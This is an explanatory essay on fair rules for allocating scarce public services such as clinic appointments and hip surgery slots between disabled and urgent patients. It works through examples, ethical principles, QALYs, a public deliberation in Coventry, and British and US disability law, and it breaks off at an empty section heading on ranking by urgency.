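# Allocating public services by algorithm: fair rules for disability and urgency

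## What it means to allocate a public service by rule

Public bodies often have too few appointments, care hours or transport seats to meet demand, and they share out what they have by rule. An allocation rule is a fixed procedure, run by software or on paper, that determines who receives a scarce service and in what order. Such a rule is harder to write when some of the people asking are disabled and others get worse while they wait.

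Suppose a clinic has one 20-minute gap left this week. A woman who uses a wheelchair rang on Monday to book a routine check. She needs all 20 minutes, because moving her onto the couch takes time. A man rang on Wednesday about a leg wound that looks worse every day. He can walk in and needs ten minutes.

If the clinic goes by who rang first, the woman gets the gap. If it goes by who loses more by waiting, the man does. He also gets it if the clinic wants to see as many patients as possible, since that leaves ten minutes for somebody else. A coin toss gives them even odds, which is generous to the woman if you think the wound matters more. If the clinic limits everyone to ten minutes, the woman can attend, but there isn't enough time to examine her.

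Most people would see the man whose condition is worsening before a patient due a routine check, and for a single week that seems right. But the clinic probably gets a call like his every week. If those calls always take priority, the routine check never happens, and routine checks are how clinics catch some conditions before they worsen.

First come, first served can favour some people for reasons unrelated to need, even though nobody has to judge between them. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) reviews eight ways of rationing treatment and rejects this one, arguing that it favours people who hear about a service early, travel quickly and can queue without giving up work or child care. *Whom Should Be Saved?*, an ethical framework for rationing COVID-19 treatment, cites a similar argument about people who face barriers to seeking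 care. For example, a deaf patient whose clinic only takes bookings by phone, or a disabled person who can't ring until a carer arrives, joins the queue late however great their need.

The scarce services at issue are clinic and hospital appointments, intensive care beds, donor organs, hours of home care, seats on paratransit (door-to-door or kerb-to-kerb shared transport for people who cannot use ordinary buses and trains), and crossing time (the seconds of green light that pedestrians get at a junction). Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, describes the wider class as scarce resources that society controls or regulates and has decided not to allocate through a market. Countries differ on which resources these are. Iran, for example, has a market in kidneys.

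These services are publicly provided goods, which differ from what economists call "public goods". An example of a public good is national defence, where protecting one resident takes nothing away from another and neither can be excluded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses the term private goods for things that are both rivalrous (my use leaves less for you) and excludable (the provider can turn you away). A hospital bed is a private good in that sense, even when the state pays for it. Pedestrian crossing time fits less neatly, because twenty people can cross on the same green light, but each extra second leaves less time for drivers.

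### The basic ways to choose

- Arrival order: the service goes to whoever asked first. The provider needs to know almost nothing about people except when they asked.
- Lottery: everyone eligible gets the same chance, or in a weighted lottery some groups get better odds. Lotteries are cheap and hard to corrupt, but a plain one ignores how much each person stands to lose.
- Priority tiers: the rule sorts people into classes and serves each class in full before it considers the next. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show that the relative gap between groups' chances can then grow without limit as capacity shrinks.
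- Points score: the rule adds up weighted factors, such as waiting time and medical condition, and ranks everyone on one scale. The US organ network worked this way when Persad and colleagues described it, with waiting time counting most for kidneys and sickness counting heavily for hearts.
- Reserves: the provider sets aside a share of capacity for a named group. In the version that *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (2021) describes, each share has its own ranking, so a patient who is far down one list may be near the top of another.
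- Optimisation: software searches for the allocation that gives the largest total of something, such as patients seen or years of life gained. Anyone who takes more capacity for the same counted benefit tends to lose out unless the designer adds a limit.

Real systems mix these methods. The US National Academy of Sciences recommended tiers for COVID-19 vaccines and accepted a lottery within a tier if doses ran short. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) describes that advice and tests what the public thinks of lotteries. In the study, 15,380 people in 14 countries read about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of vaccine. Half, chosen at random, read that a lottery would pick the nurses, and the other half read that independent expert physicians would pick those likely to benefit most. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for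 the physicians.

The committee scored higher in every country, although ratings of the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India. The comparison slightly favors the committee, because the vignette describes it as expert and free of personal ties. It also doesn't show how a lottery would compare with first come, first served, the method it would often replace. Still, a public body that adopts a lottery because ethicists like it should expect to have to explain the choice.

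### Disability, urgency and the terms around them

A rule has to distinguish two meanings of "disability". The word can mean an impairment, a feature of a person's body or mind such as paralysis, blindness or dementia, or it can mean the barrier that a service puts in front of someone with an impairment. British disability activists developed the second meaning into the social model. The disability studies essay *Impairment* explains that, in this model, disability is the process that turns an impairment into an obstacle. Early versions of these ideas dealt only with physical conditions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* notes that adequate definitions have to cover intellectual and psychiatric disabilities too.

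The woman at the clinic has an impairment, say weakness in her legs. The barriers are a couch that doesn't lower and a ten-minute slot. Her access need is what she requires to use the service at all, here the 20 minutes and some help getting on and off the couch. Which of these a rule should use depends on the service. A council deciding how many hours of home care someone gets has to know what the person cannot do alone, so the impairment and its effects are central. A clinic booking a routine check mostly needs to know what to provide, and a diagnosis is a poor guide to that because two people with multiple sclerosis may need quite different things from the same appointment.

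Identical treatment means applying the same rule to everyone regardless of their differences, such as giving each person a ten-minute appointment. A reasonable adjustment is a change to a rule or service, such as a double appointment, that removes a disadvantage for a disabled person at proportionate cost. The US legal terms are "reasonable modification" and "reasonable accommodation."

How much an adjustment reduces efficiency depends on what you count. Efficiency means getting the most service or benefit from a fixed capacity, and an easy measure for the clinic is the number of patients who attend. A three-hour session of ten-minute slots takes 18 patients, or 17 if one patient gets a double slot, a loss of about 6%. Economists and computer scientists use the term "price of fairness" for the proportion of total output that a provider gives up to meet a fairness condition. But if the woman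 would have been one of the 18, staff could not have examined her in ten minutes, so only 17 of those visits would have been useful. If you count only useful visits, the adjustment loses nothing. I expect few real cases to work out so neatly, but it is worth counting useful visits before estimating the loss.

Urgency is how much worse off a person becomes for each unit of time they wait. Severity is how badly off the person is now, whether or not waiting makes it worse. Someone with constant, unchanging hip pain is a severe case and may not be an urgent one, while a small tumour that causes no pain can be very urgent. Valente, Testi and colleagues (2009), in *A model to prioritize access to elective surgery*, built this difference into a waiting-list system at a large hospital in Genoa. Surgeons there put each patient into one of five classes, each with a maximum wait:

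| Surgeon's assessment | Maximum wait |
|---|---|
| Evident fast progression, with delay affecting the outcome | 8 days |
| Potential fast progression, with delay affecting the outcome | 30 days |
| Severe pain, dysfunction or disability, no fast progression | 60 days |
| Mild pain, dysfunction or disability, no fast progression | 180 days |
| No pain, dysfunction or disability, no fast progression | 360 days |

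So a patient in no pain whose disease may progress quickly goes ahead of a patient in severe pain whose condition is stable. Severity counts only among patients whose disease is not progressing quickly. The table lists "disability" as a kind of severity, but the classes do not separate a disability that the operation would relieve from one it would leave unchanged. A surgeon assessing a long-term wheelchair user for a hernia repair would have to decide which was meant.

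Other writers use these words differently. Hadorn (2000), in *Setting Priorities for Waiting Lists*, defined urgency as severity combined with the expected benefit of treatment and the natural history of the condition. That is a sensible basis for a priority score but a poor definition of urgency here. If doctors expect a disabled patient to gain less from an operation, Hadorn's definition makes that patient less urgent, however fast the condition is getting worse. It is better to separate urgency from expected benefit, so that anyone who wants expected benefit to count has to say so. "Need" is vaguer still. According to *Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion*, some writers take it to mean severity, some capacity to benefit, and some think it depends on both.

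"Benefit" is also ambiguous. Das separates three principles that people often confuse: helping the neediest, getting the best final result and achieving the greatest improvement. Suppose three people's health is scored from 0 to 100, and treatment would take Ann from 20 to 35, Ben from 70 to 95 and Cara from 45 to 80. The first principle would pick Ann, who is worst off now, the second Ben, who would end up healthiest, and the third Cara, who would gain the most. "Give it to whoever will benefit most" could describe Ben or Cara, so a software developer given that instruction would have to guess.

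### Written rules, predictive models and language models

A public body can put any of these choices into practice in several ways. Officials can write a rule themselves, choosing the factors and how much each one counts. They can use a predictive model, for which they choose an outcome, such as an emergency admission within a year, and a computer works out from past records which facts about a person best predict it. They can also use a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text. It can read a request in the patient's own words, ask follow-up questions and then book a slot or pass the case to someone else.

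Under any of these methods, one person gets the 20 minutes and another doesn't, so somebody still has to decide which differences between the two should count. The methods differ in where that judgement is made. With a written rule, it is in the list of factors. With a predictive model, much of it is in the choice of outcome and in whose records the computer learned from. With a language model, it is in the instructions, the training and, to some extent, how the patient words the message. A man who types "leg a bit worse" may be sicker than one who sends three careful paragraphs, and people with a learning disability or aphasia (difficulty using language after brain damage) may well send the shorter message.

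Changing the method of allocation can change who gets help on a very large scale. Nevada used to allocate extra school funding by a formula based on income, then switched to a model that predicts which pupils are at risk of not graduating. *Building Fairer Futures* (Le and Espinoza, 2024) reports that the number of pupils who qualified fell from 288,000 to 63,000. Both methods were meant to identify pupils who needed help, but the switch changed the measure of need from income to predicted risk of not graduating.

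Johnson and Zhang (2022) argue in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* that US social service agencies mostly ration by rules that predate algorithms, although people often debate allocation algorithms as if the alternative were a thoughtful official who weighs each case. They call this method categorical prioritisation. Officials choose which attributes of applicants should earn priority, divide continuous measures into categories (for instance, income below a threshold), and decide by hand which categories come first. Johnson and Zhang traced the method in waiting lists for housing vouchers (rent subsidies for poorer households) and in school funding formulas. At the clinic, it would mean sorting callers into "urgent", "soon" and "routine" and writing down that urgent goes first.

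They see three main differences between hand-made rules and a predictive algorithm: whether anyone has formally stated the basis for priority, what part power plays in setting it, and whether people choose the decision rules or a model derives them from data. They also think researchers have given too little attention to the drawbacks of hand-made rules and to the chance that prediction could narrow inequalities. I find the case for comparing the two persuasive, even if one doubts their hopes for prediction. If a council already ranks people with a crude points table, showing that a model makes mistakes tells us little unless we also know whether it makes more mistakes than the table, and about whom.

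Hand-made rules have faults that are easy to miss. *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) cites research on people with high needs who go without because they cannot manage the paperwork to prove they belong in a category such as disability. It also reports a survey experiment with 4,378 US parents on how a school district should share out a few tutors. Of the parents, 61% thought a predictive model fairer than a simple rule and 81% thought it fairer than a weighted lottery. Slim majorities thought the model fairer than a school counsellor's judgement or parents' own requests.

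Then the parents read that the model had wrongly rated children who moved often as low need, because it had no test scores or grades from their old districts. Most of the parents who had first called the model fairer now opposed using it. The same fault could easily affect disabled people. Someone who has missed appointments because the building had no lift has fewer medical records, and a model may treat that as a sign of good health.

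Johnson and Zhang's cases all come from American social programmes, and individual judgement decides more in some other services. Doctors, for example, have a good deal of discretion in choosing which patients to ventilate. Such discretion does not guarantee fairness to disabled people, and *Disability Bias in Patient Prioritization* cites studies that found biased views of them to be prevalent among physicians. Sometimes an official rule exists but is little used. Italy's government adopted urgency classes for surgery in 2002, but Valente and colleagues found that hospitals struggled to apply them and generally admitted patients in order of arrival, adjusted by broad and subjective views of urgency. Finding out what a new rule would change there therefore requires comparing it with the admissions records, not just the 2002 classes.

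## Deciding which differences between users should count

Anyone who writes an allocation rule has to decide which facts about people may change the result. Disability is one of the hardest to decide on, because the same impairment can be a reason to move someone up a list, move them down, or leave them where they are.

Suppose a surgeon has one place left this month for a hip replacement and two people want it. Joan had a stroke ten years ago that weakened her left side, and she uses a wheelchair. Her worn hip now stops her getting from bed to chair without help. Peter has no illness besides his worn hip. He walks with a stick and has given up his allotment because of the pain. They are both 64 and joined the list in the same week. Neither hip is getting worse quickly, so neither case is more urgent than the other.

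### Three ways disability can enter a rule

Joan can't have the operation without a hoist and an extra half hour in theatre, however high she is on the list. Her disability is a barrier here, and fairness means offsetting it so that she gets the same operation as Peter when her turn comes. Needing the hoist and the extra time isn't a reason for her to go before him. The extra half hour will sometimes make another patient wait longer.

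Disability can also be part of the need. A bad hip harms Joan's life more than Peter's because she has no strong leg to rely on and now depends on a carer to get up in the morning. That is a reason to treat her sooner. The same reason would apply to Peter if a bad shoulder stopped him using his stick, so the rule can be based on what each person can no longer do, without using the diagnosis.

Patients also differ in how much they can expect to benefit from treatment. Suppose that, on a scale where 0 is a state as bad as being dead and 1 is full health, the operation would take Joan from 0.3 to 0.5 and Peter from 0.6 to 0.9, for ten years each. Joan's final score could be lower because her stroke makes the operation less likely to succeed, or because the operation would go perfectly but leave her with the weak left side she already has. Some scales would also miss what she gains. A questionnaire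 about walking distance would record no improvement even if she could get out of bed alone again.

A form with a single "disabled" box mixes all of this together. A designer who adds points for the box may raise the priority of people who only needed a hoist, and one who subtracts points for poor outcomes may cancel the points Joan got for need.

### What the main principles imply for Joan and Peter

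The oldest idea is to treat like cases alike. Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, describes a popular version in which fairness is simply the equal and impartial application of rules. This usefully rules out favours for the surgeon's friends, but an impartial time limit in theatre could still shut Joan out, just as the ten-minute limit would fail the wheelchair user at the clinic. Someone therefore still has to decide which similarities between cases matter.

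*Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) imagines six people who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek denied that the numbers alone oblige anyone to save the five. He argued that if the drug belonged to David, nobody could show him that it would be worse for him if the five died than if he did, and that it would be absurd to tell him to consider their combined happiness. Taurek was inclined to give each person an equal chance, though his readers disagree about whether he thought others had to do the same.

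For Joan and Peter, that suggests a coin toss. Taurek's argument would help Joan more if her extra half hour displaced a second patient as well as Peter, since he would not treat two against one as decisive. But the argument does not apply well to a hospital, because it relies on the drug being private property. Taurek accepts that an army doctor holding the drug for five soldiers would owe it to them. A public hospital is more like the army doctor, and it owes something to everyone on its list.

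The philosopher John Broome has a theory of how to treat people fairly when several of them have a claim to a good. By a claim he means a reason to give someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, quotes his central principle, that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". If two people have equal claims to one indivisible thing, perfect fairness would mean giving it to neither, which is usually a senseless waste. A lottery is second best, because it gives them equal chances but unequal results. If one person's claim is stronger, that person gets better odds. Broome also lets other considerations outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he says that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five anyway.

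On this view, a weighted lottery might give Joan two chances to Peter's one. Hooker finds such lotteries implausible when claims are far apart. He argues that if one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger, it would be wrong to run even a one in a thousand risk of the second person getting it. Piller answers that Broome's theory does not recommend a lottery in such cases, because giving the medicine to the person with the much stronger claim is already fairer. On this reading, weighted lotteries are for near ties. It is harder to decide what people have a claim to. If it is treatment for a worn hip, Joan's and Peter's claims are equal, but if it is a tolerable level of functioning, Joan's is much stronger.

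Giving priority to the worse off favours Joan too, whether "worse off" refers to this month or to her life as a whole. Persad and colleagues note that writers use both senses. Maximising total benefit favours Peter. With efficiency measured as years of life multiplied by health score, he gains 3 and she gains 2, so choosing Joan gives up a third of what the slot could produce. This proportional loss is the "price of fairness" in this case. To prefer her on a combined score, the hospital would have to count each unit of her gain at least one and a half times as much as his. No principle determines that number, and Persad and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen's remark that justice requires giving the deprived person more but doesn't specify how much more.

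"Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions" is useful mainly because it separates insufficient principles from flawed ones among the eight it surveys. An insufficient principle ignores something that matters but can be combined with others. Lotteries, saving the most lives and prognosis are in this group. A flawed principle takes irrelevant factors into account, so designers should leave it out of any combination. The paper classifies treating the sickest first as flawed because a transplant candidate who is healthier today may have a progressive disease and be worse off later, when no organ is left.

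The complete lives system, proposed by Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, combines five principles and gives people between about 15 and 40 the best chance of treatment. They designed it for life-saving treatments that are persistently scarce, such as heart transplants, and said it would be premature to run health care as a whole that way, so it can't settle which of two patients should get a hip replacement first. *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, by Cookson and Dolan, compares need, maximising and egalitarian principles on a hypothetical choice among four patients. Researchers had also put this choice to small groups of the public, who seemed to want a mixture of all three principles.

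On these facts, Joan has the better case because her need is clearly greater and her gain, though smaller, is still worthwhile. If the operation would take her only from 0.3 to 0.32, many people who care about the worse off would choose Peter instead, and Persad and colleagues think that choice is often justified.

### The quality-adjusted life year

The scores above come from the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, the unit health economists use to combine length and quality of life. As Beckstead and Ord explain in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, economists calculate a treatment's benefit by multiplying the years a person will live with it by a quality weight between 0 and 1, then subtracting the same figure for their future without it. Twenty years at a weight of 0.5 and ten years in full health both come to 10 QALYs. A health service then gets the most total health from a fixed budget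 by funding the treatments that yield the most QALYs for the money.

Suppose that life with a certain impairment has a weight of 0.7. An ambulance service can save one of two people, each of whom would live ten more years. A clinic can cure the impairment in a third person.

| Treatment, with effects lasting ten years | QALYs if the weight is 0.7 | QALYs if the weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Save the life of someone without the impairment | 10 | 10 |
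| Save the life of someone with the impairment | 7 | 10 |
| Cure the impairment | 3 | 0 |

If a year of life with an impairment is given a weight of 0.7 in calculating quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), saving a disabled person counts for less than saving someone without the impairment. Raising the weight to 1 makes the two lives count equally, but then curing the impairment counts for nothing, and no budget based on QALYs would pay for it. John, Millum and Wasserman call this the "QALY trap".

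Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, made the best-known objection to using QALYs to choose between patients, though he accepted using them to choose between two treatments for one patient. He argued that you can prefer one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort without believing that a stranger's healthy year should come before your three. He called the result "double jeopardy" because someone left paraplegic by an accident could then be refused life-saving treatment on the grounds of their resulting low quality of life. Harris thought each life counts for one, and that a health service should save as many lives as it can, however many life-years that produces.

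His own example compares someone who would survive indefinitely with paraplegia and someone who would have about five years in perfect health. It works only if the weight for paraplegia is extreme. At a weight of 0.7, the patient with paraplegia has the larger weighted total after a little over seven years. But the objection doesn't depend on that example, since in the table the gap appears whenever two people would live equally long.

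The dispute became public in the United States. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing*, it grew out of the 1990 Americans with Disabilities Act and Oregon's 1992 plan to ration Medicaid treatment partly by quality of life. Medicaid is the public insurance scheme for poorer people.

One reply to Harris is that preferring larger benefits to smaller ones isn't discrimination, because the same calculation applies to everyone. This reply works only if a year of life is a smaller benefit to the disabled person. Persad and colleagues cite a British weight of 0.85 for a year lived with moderate mobility impairment, and note that someone used to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else does. Some of the 0.15 reduction may also come from steps and narrow doors, in which case a patient loses priority for treatment because of barriers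 in buildings.

Singer, McKie, Kuhse and Richardson tried a different defence, which Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* sets out for students. They asked what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing who they will turn out to be. Suppose you have an even chance of being either person in the table. Always saving the non-disabled person gives you an expected 5 QALYs, tossing a coin gives 4.25, and always saving the disabled person gives 3.5. A self-interested chooser would therefore pick the rule that saves the non-disabled person.

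Harris answered in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance* (1995) that any measure that justifies allocations by combining life expectancy and quality of life is still open to his charge. His opponents replied in *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance* that he had drawn mistaken conclusions from their view. Harris's 1987 point still seems good here. The veil turns a conflict between two people into a gamble by one person, and the original question was whether that is legitimate.

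John and colleagues think a moderate priority for the worse off avoids the trap. As a rough illustration, if the weight stays at 0.7 but each QALY for a person with a long-standing impairment counts 1.4 times, saving that person's life is worth 9.8, almost the same as 10, and curing the impairment is worth 4.2. But the extra weight a society thinks fair may not be the one that closes the gap. Extra weight also helps less when an impairment is new, because someone who will go blind from an illness next week has had as good a life so far as anyone else.

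Beckstead and Ord built their case on that sort of patient. Alice and Beth are healthy 20-year-olds who have caught a fatal disease, and the clinic can treat only one of them. It can give Alice 45 years of life, blind (X). It can give Beth 60 years, blind (Y), or 35 years in full health (Z), and after much thought Beth strongly prefers Z. Compare the options in pairs:

- Between X and Y, Y seems right, because both women would be blind and Beth gains 15 more years.
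- Between Y and Z, Z seems right, because Beth prefers it and Alice is no worse off.
- Between X and Z, X seems right, because Alice gains ten more years, and only her blindness counts against her.

So Y ranks above X, Z above Y, and X above Z. A public body that ranked its options this way could pay a penny for each switch to a higher-ranked option and end up back at its first option with less money. Any consistent ranking has to drop one of the three judgements. With blindness weighted at 0.5, the QALY totals are 22.5 for X, 30 for Y and 35 for Z, so the QALY approach drops the judgement that X ranks above Z, which is the one that protects Alice.

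Another possible rule gives the right to treatment to whoever could gain the most years, and lets that person choose the treatment. With all three options open, Beth wins and picks Z. But if the vial for Y falls off the table as the doctor is about to inject her, the longest life she could have is now 35 years, and the doctor has to treat Alice instead, even though nobody was going to use Y. Lotteries lead to the same conflict when the rule allocates chances of treatment instead of treatment itself.

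Beckstead and Ord conclude that the QALY approach is more plausible than its critics allow, because every rival must also accept something unpalatable. They admit that cyclic rankings are unlikely to drain real public bodies of money. *Bursting Bubbles?* argues that the problem instead comes from the tension between respecting patients' reasonable preferences and ranking treatments in any other way. On this view, adopting QALYs doesn't solve it. For example, if Beth preferred 60 blind years to 35 sighted ones, a QALY ranking at standard weights would choose the sighted years (Z) against her wishes and for nobody's benefit.

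Much of this matters less for hip surgery than for ventilators. When a treatment saves lives, a designer can count expected benefit without scoring the quality of the lives saved, if they accept some loss of total QALYs. When a treatment improves lives, the rule has to measure the improvement somehow, so Joan's case depends on whether the scale can register what she gains.

### The case against special priority

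Giving one group priority makes everyone else wait longer. Suppose 100 people are waiting for surgery, and each week ten join the list and ten have their operation. If patients are treated in the order they joined, everyone waits ten weeks. If two of the ten newcomers go straight to the front each week, they hardly wait and the others wait twelve and a half weeks. If five do, the others wait twenty. The average wait is still ten weeks in both cases, because the number of operations hasn't changed.

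Opponents also argue that the categories are crude. "Disabled" covers Joan, but it also covers a man with one arm who is otherwise thriving, and he would skip ahead of people in much worse trouble. A label can also hurt the people it is meant to help, because they have to declare something private and others on the list may resent them. Nor does priority fix the cause of the problem. If too few theatres have hoists, buying more would help Joan and everyone after her, and hiring more surgeons would shorten the wait for all.

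These are good arguments against giving points for belonging to a group. They are much weaker against providing a hoist or a longer slot, which moves nobody up the list. They are also not arguments against counting what Joan can't do because of her hip, since the hospital would count the same loss in Peter. Narrow criteria also limit the delay for other patients. If only one newcomer in fifty goes to the front in the example above, the others wait a day or two longer. More capacity would be better, but the surgeon still has one place this month and somebody has to get it.

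Some disabled people join a waiting list late because of a barrier, such as a deaf patient whose clinic takes bookings only by phone. Moving her joining date back to when she first tried to book corrects that wrong without assuming anything about other deaf people.

### What the Coventry participants accepted

A public deliberation in the English Midlands came to a similar view of group categories. *Prioritising the elective care waiting list in Coventry and Warwickshire* (Patel, Sanichar and Beckett, 2022) reports on around 50 local people who spent 12 hours over four online workshops discussing how hospitals should order patients for planned treatment. They heard from specialists and worked through invented patient cases. The workshops were meant to inform a scoring tool for the local hospital trust.

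| Response | Factors |
|---|---|
| Almost all groups agreed | Earlier admission for the condition; other health conditions that affect the patient |
| Most participants agreed | Disability related to the condition; serious effects on mental health or quality of life; visits to a GP or emergency department because of the condition; length of wait |
| Opinion divided | Being unable to work or attend school; caring for someone; being an NHS worker unable to work; age |
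| Few agreed | Ethnic group; diet, smoking and drinking; living in a deprived area; being unable to volunteer |

So disability counted only if it was related to what the patient was waiting for. Participants mostly accepted a related disability as part of the patient's need. They wanted the NHS to deal with inequalities between groups before people reach the list, partly through better service design. Whether a disability is related can be harder to judge than it looks. A deaf man's deafness has nothing to do with his cataract, but if he lip-reads, losing his sight cuts him off from conversation. Under the Coventry factors, this could count only under quality of life.

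Participants worried about double counting. Joan's stroke, for example, could earn points as a disability, as another health condition and as an effect on quality of life. They also feared that some people would not report a disability and that others would exaggerate one. They worried strongly about cheating in the first workshop but less by the third, when many thought that a dishonest minority shouldn't hold up improvements for everyone else. Few were comfortable with a computer setting the final order without a person involved, but participants also wanted clinicians to follow clear guidelines.

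A majority of participants preferred a fuller scoring system to the existing one, provided the hospital could collect the data efficiently and make the measures fair. This is evidence of what the public may accept after hearing the arguments, but only about 50 people from one area took part, and Patel and colleagues give no percentages to show how large the majority was. Participants also supported counting length of wait, while Persad and colleagues would leave arrival order out.

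The Strategy Unit, an NHS analysis team that had recommended changing how patients reach and move through waiting lists, also paid a philosopher to check its own proposals. Hobbs (2022), in *Strategies to reduce inequities in access to planned care*, found none of them "ethically unviable". The unit's director wrote in the foreword that no ethical barrier remained. Hobbs is more cautious, and says that difficult decisions are still to be made and recommends consulting the public widely before using non-clinical factors.

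Hobbs takes fairness to mean giving each person their due, which usually means treating people in proportion to their need. A dentist who took two teeth out of every patient because the last one needed it would be treating people identically but badly. For waiting lists, Hobbs suggests comparing patients in the same class of clinical need by how much the wait affects their lives, including whether someone can drive them, whether they can shop online and whether they have a garden. These criteria would probably give Joan higher priority, and might do the same for a non-disabled man who lives alone on a fifth floor. Hobbs also warns that groups who learn of their priority only afterwards may feel patronised, and that QALYs, as the NHS uses them, risk reinforcing existing disadvantage.

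The review allows that one patient might go ahead of another who has waited "a little longer" if the effect on wellbeing is severe. It adds that guidelines must limit how much longer, or a steady stream of people in worse circumstances could delay someone with a comfortable home forever. Hobbs doesn't propose a limit, so a hospital that adopted the idea would have to choose one, and the people it consults should include those who would wait longer as a result.

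## Checking what the law requires and forbids

If a hospital decides that Joan should have her hip replaced before Peter, it still has to check whether it can lawfully write that into a rule. Its lawyers would ask, in order, whether the hospital must adjust the rule for disabled people, whether it may favour them, whether it may rank patients by urgency, and whether a person must be able to review the result. The answers depend on the country and the service, and some of the US answers changed during 2026.

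### The duty to adjust

Under section 20 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, a public body must make reasonable adjustments when a disabled person faces a substantial disadvantage, meaning one that is more than minor or trivial. The disadvantage may come from a "provision, criterion or practice" such as a ten-minute appointment, from a physical feature such as a step, or from the lack of an aid such as a hoist. The body can't normally pass the cost on to the disabled person.

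Under Schedule 2 of the *Equality Act 2010*, the duty to make reasonable adjustments is owed to "disabled persons generally", so a clinic can't wait for a wheelchair user to ring before working out how to offer a double slot. If its booking software can't record double slots, the clinic has a legal problem from the day it switches the software on. The duty doesn't require adjustments that would fundamentally alter the service or that the public body has no power to make.

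Joan's hoist and extra half hour come under this duty. Backdating the joining date of a deaf patient who couldn't book by phone probably does too. It is harder to argue that the duty covers Joan's place in the queue, because it isn't obvious that any hospital practice has put her at a disadvantage there. But an adjustment can sometimes mean skipping a queue. In *Archibald v Fife Council* (2004), a road sweeper who could no longer walk applied for more than 100 other council jobs and failed at the competitive interviews. The House of Lords held that the council's duty could extend to moving her into a post without a competitive interview. That was an employment case under an earlier Act, so it supports a similar argument about waiting lists but doesn't settle it.

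In the United States, title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local governments, and section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 covers anyone who takes federal money. Regulations under both require "reasonable modifications" unless these would fundamentally alter the service. In *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (Federal Register, 2024), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained that its rewritten section 504 rule copied the matching parts of the ADA regulation because Congress wanted the two laws read consistently.

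Tennessee's Medicaid programme cut the hospital days it would pay for from 20 a year to 14. Among Medicaid patients who used a hospital, 27.4% of disabled patients had needed more than 14 days, against 7.8% of the others. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the cut because it found that disabled patients had meaningful access to the same 14 days as everyone else. This matters for care budgets, because it means an equal cap can be lawful even when it leaves disabled people further short of what they need. A clinic that refuses a double appointment has a weaker case, since a patient whom staff can't examine in ten minutes gets no real access.

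Article 5(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also obliges states to take all appropriate steps to ensure reasonable accommodation, and the convention defines refusing it as a form of discrimination. Britain and the EU have ratified the convention. The United States signed it in 2009 but has not ratified it.

### Favouring disabled people

British discrimination law is asymmetric on disability. Section 13 of the *Equality Act 2010* bans treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex, race or disability. For sex and race the ban applies in both directions, so a hospital that gave women extra points for being women would need a specific exception to defend itself against a claim by a man. Under section 13(3), however, a non-disabled person can't claim disability discrimination only because somebody treated disabled people better.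 Peter therefore couldn't bring that claim if the hospital gave Joan points for being disabled, but she could if it gave him points for not being disabled.

The exemption only defeats claims by people who aren't disabled, and the Act treats each disability as a separate characteristic. Suppose a rule gives five points to wheelchair users and a blind patient drops down the list as a result. Section 13(3) wouldn't defeat her claim, so the hospital would have to defend the points as an adjustment for wheelchair users or on some other ground. The exemption also doesn't stop Peter from arguing that the rule disadvantages people of his age or ethnic group. These are further reasons to base points on what a person can't do rather than on their diagnosis.

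US law has a similar asymmetry. Since 2008 the ADA has barred claims that someone was discriminated against for not having a disability, and the title II regulation lets public bodies give disabled people more than it requires. Article 5(4) of the UN convention is slightly tighter. Special measures don't count as discrimination when they are "necessary to accelerate or achieve de facto equality", so a state relying on it would have to show that giving disabled people priority was necessary. Germany's constitutional court drew on the convention in its 2021 judgment on triage.

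None of these provisions requires a hospital to put Joan first. The closest to such a requirement in Britain is the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010*. A public authority must have "due regard" to the need to advance equality of opportunity, which includes taking account of disabled people's disabilities. Meeting the duty may involve treating some people more favourably, but it doesn't permit anything the rest of the Act prohibits.

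The duty to have due regard governs how a body makes a decision. *Briefing note for Integrated Care Boards on legal duties* (Stockwell, 2022) explains the duty to the boards that plan NHS care in England, and uses a dispute over stroke services in Kent to show how much freedom it leaves. Planners chose three hospitals for specialist stroke units and closed the service at a fourth, near deprived Thanet. Residents sued. The planners had considered deprivation without making it a key criterion, and had assessed the effect on people with protected characteristics. The court found that they had met both the equality duty and a separate NHS duty to have regard to reducing health inequalities, because neither duty dictates a particular result. Designers who want to defend a rule should therefore record what they considered, when they considered it, and why they rejected the other options.

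Stockwell wrote her note because, according to the Strategy Unit, health leaders were confused about what the law allowed. She concludes that the law doesn't impede any of the unit's proposals, including putting some patients ahead of others because of how treatment would affect their family life or work, though she calls such criteria challenging to develop. The NHS duty covers inequalities in outcomes as well as access, so she thinks a board can "arguably" consider the likely results of surgery when it decides the order of patients.

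Stockwell says in her note that she doesn't explore the Equality Act's non-discrimination law. The unit's director therefore overstated what the note had shown when he later wrote, in his foreword to Hobbs's ethics review, that there was no legal barrier. A points score that uses disability, age or long-term illness raises questions under that law, and a hospital would need separate advice on those factors before relying on the note.

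### Ranking by urgency

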